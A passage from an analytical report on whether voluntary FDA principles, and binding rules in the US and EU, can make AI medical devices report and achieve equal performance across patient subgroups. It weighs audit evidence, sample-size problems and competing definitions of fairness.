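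The FDA also published an action plan for AI software in January 2021, nine months before GMLP. In it, the agency emphasised transparency, responded to concerns about bias and recommended adopting good machine learning practice. Even a maker that changed its practices because of the FDA might therefore have been reacting to the plan, to the GMLP principles or to a reviewer's questions.

Journal studies offer a partial check, since a change in how makers test their devices might also appear there. Walston and colleagues found that the odds of a study reporting demographics rose by about 6.5% a year. They estimated that the odds of reporting subgroup results rose by 3.9% a year, with an interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. This is not good evidence of an increase in subgroup reporting, but a worthwhile increase remains possible. One author ran the search and designed the review, which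 could have biased the selection of studies.

### What a missing figure means

The main limitation of the FDA audits is that they cover only public information. A maker may have tested its device on diverse patients, shown the FDA the results for each group, and left those results out of the summary. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Almarie and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated disclosure.

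Neither the FDA nor an industry body seems to have answered the audits directly. FDA staff came closest in a 2023 paper, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, where they conceded that the summaries "may lack some types of information needed by specific stakeholders". That passage does not give the share of confidential submissions that contain subgroup results, which is needed to judge whether makers are failing to test or only failing to publish.

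The difference matters for the dementia devices, because journal articles described the test data for ten of them and FDA summaries for two. An auditor who read only the summaries would have concluded that at least eight makers had no description of their test data to offer. Lin and colleagues argue, however, that most data on effectiveness and safety should be in the summaries. They also checked the devices' instructions for use, where the FDA's 2025 draft recommends reporting subgroup performance, and found nothing relevant to their analysis.

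Missing results do not show that a device performs unequally, either. Walston and colleagues point out that there is little evidence for or against subgroup bias in commercial medical AI. A company that is not required to publish results for each group may leave them out simply to keep the document short, though one could argue that their absence is a bad sign, because a maker with good results in every group has a commercial reason to advertise them.

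## Whether principles without requirements can secure equal performance

No regulator can penalise a maker just for ignoring the GMLP principles, and several groups want binding rules. Mehta and colleagues (2025), who scored 1,012 device summaries for transparency, called for enforceable standards. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* urges the FDA to require more and better information. Lin and colleagues suggest a dedicated regulatory system for AI devices, with stricter standards for study design and transparency. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) proposes staged evidence requirements that begin before clearance and continue after it.

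Together, they argue that outsiders need results for each group to check whether a device works equally well for everyone, but that makers gain little by publishing those results and 510(k) clearance does not necessarily require makers to produce them. They also argue that voluntary principles have left most public summaries without these results.

### Who can check a device

The claim about checking holds for the public but may not hold for the regulator, who may have seen results that the summary leaves out. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) and *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* both caution against inferring what the FDA reviewed from what it published.

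This is a fair defence of the FDA's reviewers, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between two products. It also depends on reviewers objecting to the gaps they see, and neither the 510(k) standard nor GMLP defines how large a gap is too large.

### What makers gain by publishing

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value AI startups far more for reaching clearance than for showing clinical benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes. Publishing subgroup results also carries a risk. If only one maker publishes a 15-point gap between men and women, its product looks worse than a rival's with no published results, even if the rival's gap is larger. Requiring both makers to publish would remove this disadvantage. This is a better argument for a requirement than the general complaint that companies are secretive.

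Buyers could also create the incentive. Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, told a US House committee that public benchmarks drive competition and innovation in AI, whereas regulators' evaluations are lengthy and opaque. He led the study that found racial bias in the health spending algorithm, so he takes the problem seriously. A benchmark that tested every tuberculosis program on the same X-rays and published results by sex would expose a rival that doesn't report them, without a new device rule. But someone would have to assemble the X-rays, and Obermeyer himself wants federal agencies to release health data faster and stop vendors from blocking access.

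### What device law already demands

Lin and colleagues note that a predicate device may have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so risks can accumulate over generations of devices. They cite research that traced a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) to predecessors without AI. An unmeasured gap in performance between groups can also pass from one device to the next.

However, the FDA can already legally require data. For moderate-risk devices, it can set special controls, which are binding conditions for a whole type of device. Its regulation on medical image analyzers, software that marks suspicious areas on scans, requires a test dataset with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. This is stricter than anything in GMLP. But the regulation's examples of cohorts concern diseases, confounding factors and image acquisition, not sex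 or ethnicity. In a 510(k) review, US law also allows the FDA to request only information necessary for judging equivalence, and requires the agency to consider the least burdensome way of getting it.

The 510(k) route may not be the main reason device summaries omit bias assessments. Lin and colleagues found no association between a device's route to market and whether its summary reported one. But only 23 of their 691 devices reached the market by another route, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

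### Whether voluntary reporting is catching up

Most summaries still lack subgroup results, but the share that include them is rising. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* found some evidence on fairness in 12.8% of the summaries it analysed from 2021 and 33.5% of those from 2025. These percentages overstate how common such evidence is, because they leave out 586 of the 1,105 summaries retrieved, which were excluded for containing nothing relevant. Of all 1,105, only 12% had evidence on fairness. Even if the share kept rising by about five percentage points a year, which is far from certain, it would not reach 100% until the late 2030s, and that is with summaries containing nothing relevant still excluded.

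Defenders of principles can reply that practice often comes before rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of predetermined change control plans, in which a maker agrees with the FDA in advance how it may update its model. These plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA issued guidance. But makers had a reason to want the plans, which make updates easier, and they have much less reason to disclose a gap in accuracy voluntarily.

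### Why one rule for all devices is hard to write

The relevant subgroups differ by device. Skin tone matters for a sensor that shines light through a finger, but there is no obvious reason for it to matter as much for a chest X-ray. FDA staff wrote in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that determining exactly what information is needed remained a challenge, even for public summaries.

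Fixed quotas can also be impossible to meet. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000, or about 3,400 people in the United States. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about 170 patients nationwide. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 139 patients, so a maker would have to recruit four out of five of them. A quota without exceptions would keep the device from all 3,400 patients.

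Industry has a broader concern about delay. In its comments on generative AI devices, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It wants requirements to scale with a device's risk, and industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards. It also wants evaluations to identify where a system performs reliably and where it does not, which for patient groups would mean subgroup results. The National Health Council, a coalition that includes patient organisations, has told the FDA that AI regulation must prioritise consistent performance, and its principles include clinical relevance across patient populations. The two organisations may therefore disagree more about who should set the standard than about what to measure.

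### Three different duties

A binding rule could require makers to report who was in their data, to include enough patients from each group, or to reach a minimum performance in each group.

The least burdensome requirement would be a duty to report demographics. It would expose obvious mismatches, such as a device authorized for children but tested only on adults. It would not show how accurate the device is for anyone, so a stronger version would add results for each group. Lui and Wang propose publishing sensitivity, specificity and other error rates for clinically relevant groups, with uncertainty intervals and the criteria for acceptable performance. They also propose a separate narrative naming the populations that the maker did not assess. They argue that makers can protect trade secrets by giving aggregates and ranges. They suggest that longer technical documents may not give patients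 and clinicians any practical way to challenge a bad result, but present this as a hypothesis for future research.

Requiring makers to include enough patients would make performance gaps measurable, if the rule counts the right patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues want makers to validate devices on diverse existing data and report demographics before clearance. Around the time of clearance, makers would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients. They would then run trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure outcomes such as death or disability, with planned subgroup analyses.

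Existing trials show the need for larger studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Nine of the 34 reported any subgroup analysis, five of them by sex and three by race or ethnicity. But the thresholds Abulibdeh and colleagues propose are too low to measure subgroup performance precisely. If 10% of patients have the disease, a study of 500 contains 50 cases, or about 25 of each sex, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around a sensitivity of 90%. A trial of 2,000 reduces the margin to about six points for each sex, but includes only ten cases from a minority that makes up 5% of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the figure of 500 by noting that most current trials fall short of it. This shows that the rule would change practice, but doesn't establish that 500 patients are enough.

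Only a duty to reach a minimum performance in each group addresses the gap directly, but it is also the hardest to write, because the group that fares worse can depend on the measure used. In the tuberculosis trial in Lesotho and South Africa, the program missed a larger share of men with the disease than of women with it, but it wrongly flagged 42% of healthy women and only 20% of healthy men. The trial's percentages also imply that about 26% of the people flagged in each sex had tuberculosis, so the program performed equally for men and women by that measure.

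No adjustment can remove all these differences, because tuberculosis was more common among the women in the trial (about 14%) than among the men (8%). If the program had the same sensitivity and specificity for men as it had for women, only about 16% of the men it flagged would have the disease. A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for each use. Missed cases probably matter most in a cheap screening step before a laboratory test, while false alarms might matter more in software that leads directly to surgery.

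Enforcing a performance minimum also requires data from enough patients. If a rule required 75% sensitivity in every group, the program's measured 79.5% for men would pass, but the interval around that figure starts at 64.7%. A regulator that accepts the measured figure leaves the result partly to chance, while one that requires the whole interval to be above 75% would reject the program for lack of data. If the rule instead limits the gap between groups without setting a minimum, a manufacturer can comply by making the device perform worse for the group it serves best.

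### Rules that are more specific or more binding

Five existing texts are more detailed than GMLP, legally stronger, or both.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force | Main provision on equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Makers | Binding, for medical devices from August 2028 | Sufficiently representative data and measures against bias |
| US Section 1557 rule (2024) | Health providers and insurers with federal funding | Binding | Ban on discrimination through decision tools |
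| US diversity action plans | Sponsors of clinical studies | Law passed in 2022, start tied to final FDA guidance | Enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity |
| FDA draft on pulse oximeters (2025) | Makers | Non-binding and unfinished | Limits on how far errors differ by skin pigment |
| STANDING Together (2024) | Those who create and use health datasets | Voluntary | Detailed documentation of who is in the data and who is missing |

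Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Makers must also examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and act to prevent or reduce them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate". These requirements are close to GMLP, but they carry penalties. They set no minimum number of patients and no limit on performance gaps between groups.

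According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 deferred the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines they need before the requirements apply. This supports the view that a binding phrase such as "sufficiently representative" is hard to apply until someone has worked out the details. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem.

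Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting particular AI Act duties where sectoral law, such as medical device law, already gives equivalent protection. If the European Commission used this mechanism for Article 10, the outcome would depend on how strictly the Commission judged equivalence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help directly, because a company that is not allowed to process data on ethnicity cannot compare accuracy between ethnic groups.

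Europe's device law is binding too, but it has not made AI products transparent. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* notes that only certain devices must have their main safety and performance data published. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products on the European market. The best product received 60.9% of the available points and the worst 6.4%, and only five had public information on where their training data came from.

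Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes software outside the FDA's remit. Since May 2025, covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

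Many biased tools do not use inputs such as race or sex. The health spending algorithm did not use race, and a program can miss more tuberculosis in men even if it is not given the patient's sex. The general ban still covers these tools, but the duty to search for risky ones does not. The rule also puts the burden on hospitals, which rarely have subgroup results from the maker. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI checked its accuracy and 56.9% checked it for bias.

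A law from December 2022 requires sponsors of certain drug and device studies to prepare diversity action plans, which set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity and explain how the sponsors will meet them. The requirement applies only to studies that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance. The agency issued a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version.

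Even if fully in force, the plans would probably affect few AI devices. Lin and colleagues could tell how the maker had collected its data for 305 devices, and 252 of these relied on retrospective data alone. Enrolment goals have little effect when a maker tests its software on existing scans. Sponsors also only have to set and explain their goals, not meet them.

Pulse oximeters are finger clips that estimate blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin, and they can overestimate it in people with darker skin. The FDA's 2013 guidance suggested testing them on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Its January 2025 draft recommends at least 150 people, a minimum share from each of three bands of skin tone, and limits on how much the average error may differ with pigment. The draft is the only one of the five texts with a numerical test of equal performance.

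The FDA could be so specific because the device measures a single quantity, the cause of the error is known, and the device's readings can be checked against a blood sample. Few AI devices meet all three conditions. The draft is also still not binding, and Taylor reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the FDA in the year from October 2026, below its guidance on AI devices.

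STANDING Together, an international project with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries, published 29 recommendations in December 2024, 18 for those who document health datasets and 11 for those who use them. Documentation should describe who is in the dataset, who is missing and why, how staff recorded traits such as ethnicity, and any known biases, including those in the labels. Those who build or test AI on the data should evaluate performance in relevant groups and report the limitations.

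The recommendations cover groups that GMLP does not, such as the hospitals and researchers who assemble the archives. A maker cannot report the ethnicity of its test patients if the hospital that supplied the scans never recorded it. But like GMLP, the recommendations have no penalties, and they would have more effect if journals, funders or hospital buyers insisted on them.

### Generative AI as the next test

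The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, shows that the agency is far from new requirements. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance, does not set out what evidence the agency will expect, and does not address whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

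According to Covington, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. This could get useful products to patients sooner, and monitoring could, over time, collect far more cases from small groups than a trial could. But patients in those groups would use the device before anyone knew how well it worked for them. Monitoring would reveal unequal performance only if clinics recorded both the patient's group and the correct diagnosis. Lin and colleagues warn that the FDA's current database of adverse events may miss diagnostic errors.

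The FDA still has time to set requirements for generative AI devices. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The first may have no suitable predicate and so go through De Novo review, in which the FDA can set special controls that later devices of the same type must meet. Those controls could specify groups and sample sizes suited to that type of device, which would avoid the problems of a single rule for all devices.
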